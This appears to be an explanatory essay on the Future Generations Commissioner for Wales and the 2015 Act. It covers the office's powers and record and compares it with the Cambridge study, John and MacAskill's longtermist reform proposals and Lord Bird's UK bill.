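# The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales as a model in longtermist and existential risk policy

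## What the Commissioner can do, and what the office has achieved

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is an independent official who speaks for people not yet born. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created the post and made its holder "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, served from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker succeeded her. The Commissioner advises Welsh public bodies, from local councils to the Welsh Government, and can formally review how they plan for the long term, but cannot block or overturn their decisions.

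The office has admirers outside Wales. Lord Bird has introduced bills at Westminster modelled on the 2015 Act, and researchers who study existential risks (risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) have cited the Commissioner as an example for other governments. Some of these researchers are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future, over thousands of years or more, is a moral priority. They criticise governments for short-termism, the tendency to neglect effects that fall after the next election or budget.

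### Origins and goals of the 2015 Act

The Welsh law came from a different tradition, sustainable development, the idea that people today should provide for themselves in ways that leave later generations able to do the same. *Future wellbeing policy*, a March 2026 review by the wellbeing charity Carnegie UK, traces the idea to the start of Welsh devolution. The Government of Wales Act 1998 gave the new National Assembly (now the Senedd, or Welsh Parliament) a duty to promote sustainable development, and in 2009 ministers made it the "central organising principle" of their government. A year later the UK Government abolished its Sustainable Development Commission. Wales filled the gap with a temporary Commissioner for Sustainable Futures, and the 2011 Welsh Labour manifesto promised a permanent statutory body. In 2014, before introducing the bill, ministers ran a national conversation about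 the Wales that people wanted to leave to their children and grandchildren. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2026).

The 2015 Act sets seven well-being goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. Each public body under the Act must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to these goals, take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives, and report on progress every year. It must also take account of five "ways of working", which are long-term thinking, prevention, integration, collaboration and public involvement.

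The Act at first covered 44 bodies, including the Welsh Ministers, local councils and health boards. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) puts the number at 56, after the addition of four regional committees of councils and, in June 2024, eight national bodies such as Transport for Wales.

Welsh Ministers appoint the Commissioner for seven years, after consulting a Senedd committee. The Welsh Government also funds the office, although it is one of the bodies the Commissioner monitors. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's report of a cross-party inquiry into the Act's first ten years, describes this control over the budget as a potential threat to the Commissioner's independence and candour.

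### From advice to recommendations

Most of the Commissioner's work rests on section 19 of the 2015 Act, which allows the office to advise and assist public bodies, encourage good practice and carry out research. This work covers a wide range of subjects, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has chapters on food, AI, climate, health and the economy. The Commissioner must also publish a national report once in each electoral cycle on the improvements public bodies should make. The 2025 edition contained 50 recommendations.

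Section 20 also allows the Commissioner to review how well a body is safeguarding the ability of future generations to meet their needs. The Commissioner may require the body to provide relevant information unless another law forbids it. The Commissioner must publish the findings, and may recommend changes to the steps the body is taking or to how it sets its objectives.

Under Section 22, a public body "must take all reasonable steps" to follow such a recommendation unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to, or decides on an alternative course of action. It must publish a response either way, and if it declines to follow the recommendation, the response must give its reasons and describe any alternative. The body therefore has a duty to comply by default, but it judges its own reasons for declining, and the Act sets no standard that an alternative has to meet. According to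 the official explanatory notes on *Sections 20 to 22*, a body "may disregard all or part of the recommendation" when it is satisfied that it has good reason. Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that this was not a strong power, though it was the strongest he had.

Commissioners have seldom used their power to conduct section 20 reviews. Howe completed two, one of public procurement in 2021 and one of the Welsh Government's application of the Act in 2022. For the second, she held more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and others, and the government drew up an improvement plan for 2023 to 2025 in response. Carnegie UK found that the bodies in both reviews had accepted the recommendations and worked with the office on them. But the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd committee that it was unclear whether the reviews had led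 to any change.

The caution is partly due to cost. A review needs money beyond the normal budget, and a change in accounting rules stopped the office from saving up reserves to pay for one. Walker has said that with the resources he would run a review every six months. Howe said in evidence that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a body to act. The count of two reviews is now out of date, as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) concerns a further one, on Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy").

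Other Welsh commissioners have more authority. The Welsh Language Commissioner, for instance, can set legal standards and check that bodies obey them, whereas Walker's deputy classed her own office as a "promoter", closer to a coach. Israel's experience offers an argument for keeping the office's powers limited. Two academics reminded the committee of Israel's commissioner for future generations, who could delay legislation and whose post was abolished after a single term.

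### The Act in court

In 2019 opponents of Neath Port Talbot council's decision to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School tried to use the 2015 Act to stop it. They asked the High Court for permission to bring a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. Mrs Justice Lambert refused. BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* reported that she saw no arguable case that the Act went beyond a "high-level target duty which is deliberately vague, general and aspirational", and that she thought judicial review was the wrong way to enforce such a duty. She also said the closure was consistent with the council's published objectives.

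The council's barristers gave a narrower account of the ruling. According to their chambers, 11KBW (2019), the court assumed in the claimant's favour that an individual could enforce the Act in this way, but refused permission because the council had complied with it. If that is right, the ruling left open whether individuals can sue. Howe, who chose not to intervene, pointed out that a case at such an early stage would set no precedent.

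Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that courts could probably review some of the Act's duties, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But these duties concern procedure, so a claimant who won might only get the public body to make the same decision again, more carefully. Several organisations told the same inquiry that nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, called the absence of enforceable individual rights an "intentional policy choice".

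### The M4 relief road

People most readily associate the office with the cancellation of a motorway. The Welsh Government wanted to relieve congestion on the M4 by building 23 kilometres of new six-lane road south of Newport, across the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels. The estimated cost was £1.1 billion in 2017 and, as BBC News (2019) reported, £1.4 billion by the time of the cancellation.

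Howe opposed the M4 relief road from the start of the public inquiry. Howe (2017), in *Summary Proof of Evidence*, argued that the road was not in the interests of future generations, that ministers had not properly applied the five ways of working, and that £1 billion could do more good elsewhere. She called the plan "ill-conceived" in BBC News' *M4 relief road*. When the government's barrister told the inquiry that the Act's economic, social, environmental and cultural aims would have to be traded off against one another, Howe wrote to the inquiry to disagree. She warned in BBC News' *M4 plan could set dangerous precedent, says commissioner* that ministers were misreading the law. Clark (2018), in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*, reported that the government's closing submission called her suggestions of a conflict with the Act "wholly unwarranted".

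After 83 days of hearings, the inspector recommended that the road go ahead. The final decision belonged to the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, who rejected the road on 4 June 2019. In *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport*, Drakeford (2019) gave two grounds and treated each as sufficient by itself. The first was that the cabinet had concluded in April that the cost was unacceptable given other demands on its capital budget, so there was no point in buying land for a road that would not be built. The second was the environmental damage to the Gwent Levels, to which he gave more weight than the inspector had.

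Drakeford discusses the 2015 Act in one short paragraph near the end of his letter, where he concludes that refusing the road would not breach the Act and that the Act does not oblige him to approve a scheme that would not go ahead. The letter never mentions the Commissioner, but it lists the government's well-being objectives, which exist because of the Act, among the matters he considered.

This is weak evidence that the office stopped the road. Howe had spent two years making an environmental case that overlaps with Drakeford's second ground, and she may well have made refusal easier to defend. But opposition parties, environmental groups and some Labour members of the Assembly also opposed the road, and the cabinet's objection to the cost would have stopped it without any of them. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) praised a "brave decision" and was pleased that ministers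 had considered future generations. Carnegie UK found little agreement on whether the Act led to the decision or ministers would have reached it anyway.

The refusal did not settle the matter for good. In October 2026, ahead of a new announcement on the M4, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2026) again warned against taking Wales "backwards".

The Act's influence on some less prominent decisions is better documented. Carnegie UK lists the 2021 transport strategy, the proposal for a 20-mile-an-hour limit on residential streets and the extension of free school meals to all primary pupils as policies that drew explicitly on the Act. Even in these cases, the link is to the law and its goals, and the Commissioner's own contribution is harder to isolate.

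### Ten years of results

The best evidence on whether public bodies have changed how they work comes from the Auditor General, who must examine each of them at least once between Senedd elections. Over five years, Audit Wales used a common framework to assess how 48 bodies had set their objectives. Its 2025 report drew on this work and on its wider audits of services such as housing and health. It concluded that the Act was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning, but "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Most bodies had built their well-being objectives into their main corporate strategy. Others had given the Act little or no explicit consideration, and only two of the four new regional committees had published objectives by the legal deadline.

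The Senedd committee reached much the same view. Between May and December 2025 it took 59 written submissions, heard witnesses on five days and spoke to nearly 350 members of the public. Few of those people had heard of the Act, but they liked its aims once someone explained them. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which a body adopts the Act's vocabulary without changing what it does. Witnesses broadly agreed that the Commissioner was good value for money, although the committee conceded that this was difficult to assess.

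Nobody has yet shown that the Act has made people in Wales better off, and the signs are not encouraging. Carnegie UK's annual index of social, economic, environmental and democratic wellbeing shows no improvement in Wales in any of the four over three years. Wales scores above the UK average on social wellbeing, no better than average on economic wellbeing and notably below average on democratic wellbeing. The index began too late to compare Wales before and after the Act, but official statistics on personal wellbeing, which go back further, also show little change. This does not prove that the Act failed, because the pandemic and the rise in living costs could have hidden a real benefit. Walker said in BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* that he was "frustrated at progress" and that Wales was not on target for its health, climate and nature goals.

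Critics usually blame the Act's lack of "teeth". Carnegie UK helped convene a workshop in Cardiff in January 2026 for people who work with the Act. It records that complaint but found the participants more concerned with money and institutions. In one account, the Act had been "plonked on top" of a public sector with little to spare and no incentive to follow it. Annual funding makes long-term planning hard whatever the law requires, and Audit Wales found that few councils knew in any detail how they would close their budget gaps more than two years ahead. A Commissioner with power to sue could not change that. The Equality Act has strong enforcement powers, but one participant thought it had still not changed how officials make decisions.

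The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee heard evenly divided views on enforcement and recommended modest reform. It asked the next government to consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges against decisions contrary to the Act's principles and goals, and giving the Senedd responsibility for appointing and funding the Commissioner. It also called for a rapid review of the whole Act, with draft findings by June 2027.

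Walker, the Commissioner, welcomed the report and called for the Act to have "the legal strength required to deliver real change", and for the Senedd to set up a Committee for the Future. Hutt had told the inquiry that she saw no need for further change on enforcement, though she accepted that a full review could look at the question. Her government put off any decision on evaluating the Act until after the May 2026 election. By early December, no reply to the committee from the new government had come to light.

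## What the Cambridge study and William MacAskill's work say about such offices

While the Welsh post was still new, existential risk researchers asked how much power an office like the Commissioner's should have. In *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) compared six institutions to find something the UK could use. The study first appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2018, and the 2024 version is a chapter in an anthology from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge.

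The Cambridge study argues that governments will tend to do too little about global catastrophic risks. These are events that could kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable damage, and existential risks are the extreme cases. A country that pays to reduce such a risk bears the whole cost, while the benefits spread across the world and go largely to people who do not exist yet and cannot vote.

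### Six institutions compared

Jones and colleagues looked only at bodies with an explicit remit for the future, which excluded others such as environmental regulators. They used three criteria to judge whether a body had succeeded. It should have changed present decisions, made politicians and the public discuss future generations more clearly, and lasted. They concede that the first criterion is vague, because the bodies' work differs so much that any narrow definition of impact would be unfair to some of them.

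| Country | Institution | Years | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Committee for the Future, a standing committee of Parliament | 1993– | Research and advice |
| Israel | Commission for Future Generations, an organ of Parliament | 2001–2006 | Advice, proposing bills, an effective veto |
| Scotland | Futures Forum, a company at arm's length from Parliament | 2005– | Research and public debate |
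| Hungary | Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Investigating complaints, legal enforcement |
| Singapore | Centre for Strategic Futures, in the Prime Minister's Office | 2009– | Research and training for civil servants |
| Wales | Future Generations Commissioner | 2016– | Advice, reviews and recommendations |

Finland's parliamentary committee comes out best. Its 17 members, who represent the parties in proportion to their seats, respond to a government report on the country's future every four years and otherwise choose their own subjects. They cannot block anything, but governments have tended to adopt their responses. Jones and colleagues attribute this to cross-party support from the beginning and to the members being parliamentarians, who can lobby their colleagues informally. Anderson is less favourable in *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations*,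 a working paper from the Centre for the Understanding of Sustainable Prosperity (CUSP). Successive governments resisted making the committee permanent, and Parliament did so only in 2000. The committee has a staff of three, and a former vice-chair wrote that ambitious members often think it isn't worth their time.

Singapore's centre trains civil servants to plan for unlikely but severe events. Jones and colleagues doubt that the UK could copy it, since the same party has governed Singapore for half a century and has less reason to fear the next election. The Scottish forum held more than 100 events between 2011 and 2016, but Jones and colleagues found its effect on policy hard to assess.

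The Cambridge study concluded that it was too early to judge the Welsh Commissioner. It found it promising that someone was urging public bodies to think long-term, but found no sign that the Commissioner's work covered global catastrophic or existential risks, and noted that some long-term issues lie outside Wales's devolved powers. It also wrongly describes the Commissioner's recommendations as binding, when public bodies may decline them.

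### Power and survival

The Hungarian Commissioner was one of the strongest offices of its kind. Parliament elected the holder, who had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental protection or nature conservation and could not have belonged to a political party in the previous four years. The office investigated complaints about threats to the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Jones and colleagues report that it handled more than 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successful. It could also call for an end to damaging activity, with police backing. Anderson describes two of the largest disputes. Sándor Fülöp, the Commissioner, won a court case against the Ministry of Defence over a planned military radar station. He also opposed a huge straw-burning power plant, which its backers appear to have dropped.

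The right-wing Fidesz party won the 2010 election and wrote a new constitution, which merged the post into a general office for fundamental rights from January 2012. A deputy there took over responsibility for future generations, with fewer staff and what was generally considered less political independence.

Israel's Commissioner could initiate bills and give opinions on bills in 12 policy areas. Jones and colleagues say the office also had an effective veto over legislation. Its mandate ran for five years, and nobody replaced the first Commissioner when their term ended, apparently for budgetary reasons. But members of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, had also complained that the Commission had received "too much authority to interfere in their work".

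The authors see a dilemma in these two cases. Politicians soon get rid of an office with enough power to protect future generations, but an office they will tolerate is too weak for the transformation the authors think necessary. The authors choose the feasible option because they think a small step is better than none, and they advise against giving any UK body substantive powers at first.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and both have other explanations. Hungary's reform also merged the commissioners for civil rights and for ethnic minorities into the new office, so Fidesz was not singling out future generations. Anderson treats the episode as a possible symptom of growing authoritarianism, and Jones and colleagues only infer that the Commissioner's interventions had made enemies. Sources disagree about how strong Israel's office was. The academics who mentioned it to the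 Senedd committee said it could delay legislation, while Anderson lists only investigative and advisory powers.

UK ministers also abolished the Sustainable Development Commission, even though it could only advise. Jones and colleagues think its criticism of government may have been part of the reason, and that ministers could remove it easily because no statute protected its independence. Welsh politicians also saw the need for statutory protection when they established their own Commissioner in law.

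The Welsh office has outlasted its Hungarian and Israeli counterparts. Emerging Europe's *Who speaks for tomorrow?* takes this as proof that such an institution can survive and build influence, and reports that Derek Walker receives around 800 requests for advice a year. Walker still wants more power, as he told Big Issue, the magazine Lord Bird co-founded, in *Wales' future generations commissioner warns we're not doing enough*. Both views fit the dilemma. But Labour led the Welsh Government throughout the office's first ten years, so the office's survival is weak evidence of how it would fare under a government that disliked it.

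### Two readings of the same cases

The Cambridge study's caution shaped its recommendations. Jones and colleagues wanted an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal body that needs only a few interested members. The group existed by the time the study appeared, and they hoped it would build enough support for a formal joint committee of MPs and peers. The committee would check every government bill against the interests of future generations, much as an existing committee does for human rights. The explanatory notes to each bill would describe its long-term risks, and research centres such as CSER would form an expert panel to advise ministers. Jones and colleagues also recommended that any British Bill of Rights include rights for future generations.

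They also wanted any future-generations institution to have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology. They thought only the Israeli office had anything like this, because the notes to its founding law mentioned genetic engineering, while the other institutions dealt only with environmental risks. This is unfair to Finland, whose committee, they say, must cover the effects of technological development on society.

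The authors neither recommend a UK commissioner nor list one among the ideas they considered and rejected. Those ideas include a royal commission, an annual debate in the House of Commons, and a "third house" of randomly chosen citizens with a veto over laws that threaten future people. The philosopher Rupert Read had proposed the third house, and the authors rejected it because institutions with vetoes had not lasted.

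Anderson, writing while the Cambridge study was in press, examined Finland, Hungary, Scotland and Wales and recommended a UK Commissioner for Future Generations who would scrutinise legislation, policy and government actions. He also called for a House of Lords committee and a lower discount rate in the Treasury's rules for evaluating spending, so that distant benefits would count for more.

Anderson's enthusiasm did not come from better evidence about Wales, and he also thought it far too early to tell whether the Act would work. He reports that when a committee asked Jane Hutt, then finance minister, how the Act had affected her budget, her answers cast doubt on whether it had changed the budget process at all. He feared that poorly funded bodies would relabel their existing work, and he warned against copying one country's arrangements into another.

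Much of the difference comes from the authors' different aims. Anderson wanted to make sustainable development count in government decisions, and an advisory commissioner suits that purpose. Jones and colleagues wanted a place in Parliament for risks that no existing office had taken seriously, and they put cross-party support first. Their preliminary conclusion was that a UK body might monitor legislation, do research, advise government and raise public awareness, which describes an advisory commissioner quite well. The six cases do not rule out a commissioner, but they give no particular reason to choose one over a committee.

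Anderson also worries that an institution that depends on support from all parties may last only by avoiding the most important questions, because parties often divide over real conflicts of class or economic policy. The Cambridge study does not address this concern.

### MacAskill and longtermist reform

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the best-known advocates of longtermism, wrote *Longtermist Institutional Reform* with Tyler John, then a doctoral student at Rutgers University. They sort the causes of short-termism into three kinds. The first is failures of knowledge. Nobody can be sure what a policy will do in 50 years, and it is rational to give less weight to a benefit that may never arrive, but politicians and voters also judge by the recent past because it is easier to observe. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, decision-makers may have assumed that the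 new virus would behave like SARS. The second is failures of motivation, such as impatience and partiality towards friends and family, all of whom are alive now. The third is institutional. Elections reward benefits that voters can see at once, and voters distrust long-term promises because the next government may break them.

The authors propose several reforms at once, because better information would do little about electoral incentives and longer terms of office would not improve forecasting. They want research institutes inside government, free to set their own agenda, that would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. Their main precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or very useful. They also cite the Cambridge study for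 the claim that Singapore's centre has made the country more receptive to warnings of unlikely catastrophes, but Jones and colleagues claimed only that the centre's planning methods are receptive to such warnings.

A futures assembly would have 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary and advise the government on behalf of future generations. No government has set one up. The evidence comes from ordinary citizens' assemblies, such as the Irish one that led to the referendum on abortion. These show that randomly chosen people can settle a divisive question, but the abortion question concerned present law, and the members had no instruction to represent future generations.

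John and MacAskill propose posterity impact statements, which are published assessments of how a proposed law would affect future generations. They would require one for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. A bad assessment might simply embarrass the bill's sponsors, or the sponsors might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. John and MacAskill want the assessments to have no cut-off date and no "pure time preference", which means counting a harm for less merely because it comes later. With a pure time preference of 1 per cent a year, an injury 500 years from now would count for less than a hundredth of the same injury today.

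The most radical proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations, whose consent every law would need. Most members would be citizens chosen at random, with some experts among them. Decades after they served, the state would set their pensions according to how well their policies had turned out, judged either by long-term targets or by the members then sitting. Under the second method, members would know that their judges would later be judged too, which is meant to extend the incentive beyond any one member's lifetime. Tyler John and William MacAskill call the idea speculative and think it would need a culture more focused on the long term than any modern nation has.

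John and MacAskill's proposed upper house resembles the third house that the Cambridge study rejected, since both rely on random selection and could stop legislation. They differ from the study on timing. They accept that offices with decisive powers do not currently survive, citing Hungary and Israel, and leave the upper house to the coming decades and centuries. They take this lesson from the Cambridge study, so their work does not independently confirm it. The Office of Technology Assessment complicates the lesson, because Congress abolished it even though it only gave advice.

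The essay never mentions the Welsh office. It cites Lord Bird's 2020 bill at Westminster, which would have required public bodies to assess effects over at least 25 years, as a precedent for impact statements. John's related work also leaves Wales out. *Institutions for future generations* (2019) lists 33 possible reforms, including extra votes to cast for future people and a "Court of Generations", but does not name the Welsh Commissioner. His talk *Representing future generations* (2020) names bodies in Singapore, Scotland, Finland and the United States. John endorsed Lord Bird's bill, including its plan for a UK commissioner, but criticised the 25-year period because politicians could push costs just beyond it. He therefore supported a Welsh-style office only indirectly, and offered no evidence from Wales for it.

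### Two meanings of "future generations"

The published version of the essay appeared in Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a collection from the advisory charity Longview Philanthropy. In the next chapter, Lord Bird does urge governments around the world to follow Wales. He calls the 2015 Act "one of the most important pieces of legislation enacted in modern times".

Bird's reasons concern poverty and social policy, and have little to do with extinction. He grew up in a slum and later co-founded the Big Issue, which homeless people sell on the street. He presents the British welfare state of 1948 as an earlier attempt to plan for future generations, and one that went wrong. It sent a minority of working-class children to grammar schools and prepared the rest for manual jobs that were going to disappear. In the late 1980s the government stopped paying benefits to many 16- and 17-year-olds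 living with their parents, and thousands ended up sleeping rough. Bird wonders whether a commission for future generations could have foreseen such consequences. He gives no example of the Welsh office doing so, and admits that it has been hard to change how people think through the Welsh law.

Bird and MacAskill both write about future generations, but they have different people in mind. The Welsh office exists to protect the well-being of people in one country, and the harms it deals with, such as poor health, bad housing and damage to nature, will mostly affect children already born and those born soon after. Roman Krznaric, a writer on long-term thinking, wrote in Resilience that Sophie Howe examined policy for its effects 30 years ahead. The Act also includes a goal of global responsibility, but Welsh bodies contribute to it in their capacity as Welsh bodies.

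John and MacAskill take "future generations" to mean everyone who will ever live. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years left, and future people will outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. John and MacAskill give each future person the same moral value as a person alive today, so a small reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh almost any improvement in the lives of the next two generations. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, apply the idea to politics as "institutional longtermism", the view that very long-term effects should carry significant weight when people evaluate institutions.

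The two meanings often support the same policies. Clover (2022), in a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, notes that cutting carbon emissions improves the health of people alive now and the safety of later generations, and that MacAskill treats it as a yardstick for longtermist action. The two meanings differ on where to spend limited money and attention. Better school meals would clearly count as a success under the Welsh Act, whereas a longtermist would first ask whether the benefits last for centuries. A laboratory accident that caused a pandemic would matter greatly on either view, but a Welsh council can do almost nothing about it. Even good results in Wales on health or poverty would therefore not show whether a similar office could reduce existential risk.

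### Speaking for people who do not exist

In either sense, nobody can ask unborn people what they want or receive a mandate from them. Anderson compares the Commissioner with the Welsh commissioners for children, older people and the Welsh language, who represent groups whose members they can consult. The interests of future generations are harder to define, and he worries that officials could use the phrase to justify economic growth, national security or restrictions on abortion. The risk is real. In Hungary, although the campaigners behind the office were environmentalists, the deputy who inherited Fülöp's responsibilities took up the use of human embryos and fetal tissue in product testing.

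A deeper difficulty is that present choices also affect who will exist, how many people there will be and what they will value. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but set it aside, arguing that several theories of justice between generations can still support a duty to future people. That is reasonable in a paper about institutions, but an official cannot learn from it which policy those people would prefer.

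John and MacAskill treat uncertainty about future preferences mainly as a shortage of information, which research can reduce. They base the legitimacy of a futures assembly on random selection, arguing that it would speak with nearly the authority of the whole population. That authority might persuade today's voters to accept a sacrifice, but the members would be drawn from people alive now, and it would not make them better informed about people in the year 2500. John and MacAskill accept that future generations may never truly participate in politics.

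Howe faced the same problem as Commissioner. Samuel interviewed her in *How to give future humans a voice in government* about representing people who cannot state their preferences, and she stressed involving citizens in shaping a vision of the future. In Missions Publiques' *Conversations about the future are a powerful way to move beyond conflict*, she describes an academy she founded for 30 leaders aged 18 to 30. These people are also already alive, and 30 of them cannot represent a generation. The Act gives Howe a better defence. An elected assembly chose its seven goals, so a Commissioner can hold public bodies to them without claiming to know what the unborn would say.

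That defence works because the Commissioner advises and elected politicians decide. It would be much less convincing for an upper house that could reject laws on behalf of people living thousands of years from now, whose needs no elected body has defined. Jones and colleagues hold that an institution's powers should be proportionate to how legitimate politicians and the public consider it, so a stronger office would need a better answer to this objection than Wales has had to give so far.

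## The parliamentary group and the bill to copy the Welsh law

In October 2017, Cambridge students acted on the study's first recommendation by setting up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations (APPG), with support from CSER. They launched it in Parliament on 22 January 2018. The group had no formal powers or public funding. According to CSER (2018), Daniel Zeichner MP chaired it and 17 other parliamentarians joined him, including Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal. Natalie Jones, the study's lead author, helped coordinate the student secretariat. FDSD's *All parties for tomorrow* (2018) reported that the group planned from the start to hold briefings on catastrophic risks.

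### Extreme risks and the prevention of poverty

Students and volunteers ran the APPG until March 2019, when Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over as a full-time secretariat. Hilton was a former civil servant who had founded Effective Altruism London. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritise existential risk. The group's funding also came from effective altruism and existential risk circles. Its early funders were the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on such risks. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) lists the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as later funders.

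Lord Bird, who became the group's co-chair, had a different motive. He told peers that he had spent 25 years helping homeless people before realising that he should have been preventing homelessness. Supporters of both causes complained that governments pay for emergencies but neglect to prevent them.

*Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill* (2019), a paper written to advise the group's members, cited Bird's estimate that 80 per cent of spending on poverty goes on coping with emergencies and continuing problems, and only 20 per cent on prevention or cure. It also pointed out that the government's National Risk Assessment covered only the next two years and that no minister was responsible for long-term risks. Bird used the paper to draft his bill.

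The paper recommended that any UK commissioner have a duty to ensure the government considered existential and catastrophic risks from new technology. It also suggested a commission of several people, because Israel's office had depended too heavily on the personality of one person. It considered well-being goals an "optional extra" if the only aim was to tackle short-termism. It followed the Cambridge study on powers, and warned that giving a UK commissioner much more authority than the Welsh one would probably be a mistake.

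The paper's evidence about Wales was thin and came mostly from conversations with the Commissioner's own office, which reported that the 2015 Act had encouraged officials to challenge short-term thinking. The paper also credited the Act with blocking the M4 relief road, but Drakeford's decision letter does little to support that claim.

### The bill beside the 2015 Act

Bird's bill went through several versions. The fullest is the 2021 redraft, whose text is in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*.

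| Subject | 2015 Act | UK bill, 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Seven, written into the Act | Set by ministers after a national consultation and reviewed every five years |
| New policies | No general duty to publish impact assessments | An assessment of proposed changes in spending, tax or policy, looking at least 25 years ahead |
| Future risks | A government report on future trends | A report on trends and risks over at least 25 years, with each department's plans for them |
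| Guardian | One Commissioner, appointed by Welsh Ministers | A commission, appointed by the Prime Minister with the approval of both Houses |
| Enforcement | Bodies follow recommendations or publish their reasons for declining | The same, plus investigations, court orders and fines |
| Legislature | No new committee | A joint committee of six MPs and six peers, which could examine bills and propose amendments |

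Much of the rest follows the Welsh law closely, including the central principle and the grounds on which a public body may decline a recommendation.

The bill's main addition on extreme risks is a report on the future that ministers would have to publish within a year of each general election. It would cover "high-impact, low-probability risks", global risks and risks that might emerge later. Each department would have to set out its plans to prevent or prepare for them. Public bodies would also have to take account of the need to forecast and manage emerging risks. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK's official economic forecasts, would estimate the likelihood of a severe downturn and of "total economic collapse".

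Unlike the Welsh Act, these clauses address catastrophic risk, but only to a limited extent. The Commission's general duty is a version of the Welsh Commissioner's and does not mention existential risk, despite the advice in the 2019 paper. The expert bodies that ministers would have to consult on the risk report all deal with climate or biodiversity. Changes made for defence or national security would need no impact assessment, so a decision about nuclear weapons could be made without one. Ministers could also leave material out of the report on security grounds.

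An impact assessment would measure a proposal against the public body's own well-being objectives. If it found harm, the body would have to publish a plan to reduce the harm, but could still go ahead.

The redraft was partly an attempt to win over Conservatives, who had gained a large majority in December 2019. Brian and Hilton say that the APPG's secretariat contributed significantly to "redesigning it to be more appealing to the Conservative composition of Parliament". According to UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020), the earlier version had provided for a single commissioner, used public service contracts to promote well-being, and required companies to consider their effect on well-being. Baroness Brady, a Conservative, had objected that reporting might add to companies' paperwork without changing what they did. The redraft removed the duties on companies.

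The bill still contained the powers most likely to worry a government. The Commission could ask a court to order a public body to follow its recommendations, and any person could sue a body for failing to meet its duties. A court could also impose a fine, payable to the Commission. The 2019 paper had advised against such powers.

### The bill in Parliament

Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green peer, first introduced the bill on Bird's behalf in October 2019. Bird brought it back after the general election, and the Lords debated it on 13 March 2020, as the pandemic was reaching Britain. The Hansard record is in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020). Bird drew his examples from social policy. He argued that closing mental hospitals in the 1980s had put vulnerable people on the streets, and that the Rent Act 1965, meant to protect tenants, had led landlords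 to sell the homes that poor people rented.

Lord Rees spoke in support. He said that investment decisions discount the future so steeply that they give little weight to anything after about 2050, and that the national risk register should look further ahead. He suggested that it might be prudent to pay an "insurance premium" now against global threats that could emerge in a century. He called for more "cathedral thinking", like that of the medieval builders of Ely Cathedral, who knew they would not live to see it finished. He did not discuss Wales or the proposed commissioner.

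Lord Howarth of Newport came closer to the concerns of existential risk researchers. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and his list of "existential risks" included AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, but also austerity and child poverty. He thought the Welsh law had been beneficial but asked who would hold such a powerful commissioner to account.

Lord True, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government could not support the bill "as it stands". He had reservations about creating a new public body and new duties. *Back to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (Thomas 2020) reports that Caroline Lucas introduced a version in the Commons eleven days later. Neither version became law.

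The APPG and the Big Issue then tried to build support among MPs by arranging short online meetings with young supporters of the bill in January 2021. Sixty-six MPs from eight parties took part. In May the redraft came first in the Lords ballot, which gave it priority among private members' bills, which are introduced by parliamentarians outside the government and few of which become law. Simon Fell, a Conservative MP and vice-chair of the APPG, introduced a matching bill in the Commons in June. In *Why I’m Introducing a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, he presented the pandemic as a warning to prepare for other complex problems.

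Most of the peers who spoke at the second reading on 25 June 2021 supported the bill, as Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021) shows. Lord Rees did not speak. Several peers offered evidence from Wales. Lord Wigley passed on a Senedd member's view that the Act had persuaded ministers to declare a climate emergency and to think harder before spending money on roads. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, who had chaired a commission on justice in Wales, said the Welsh duties might be too vague to enforce and lacked a proper enforcement mechanism. He welcomed the UK bill because it offered both precision and a mechanism.

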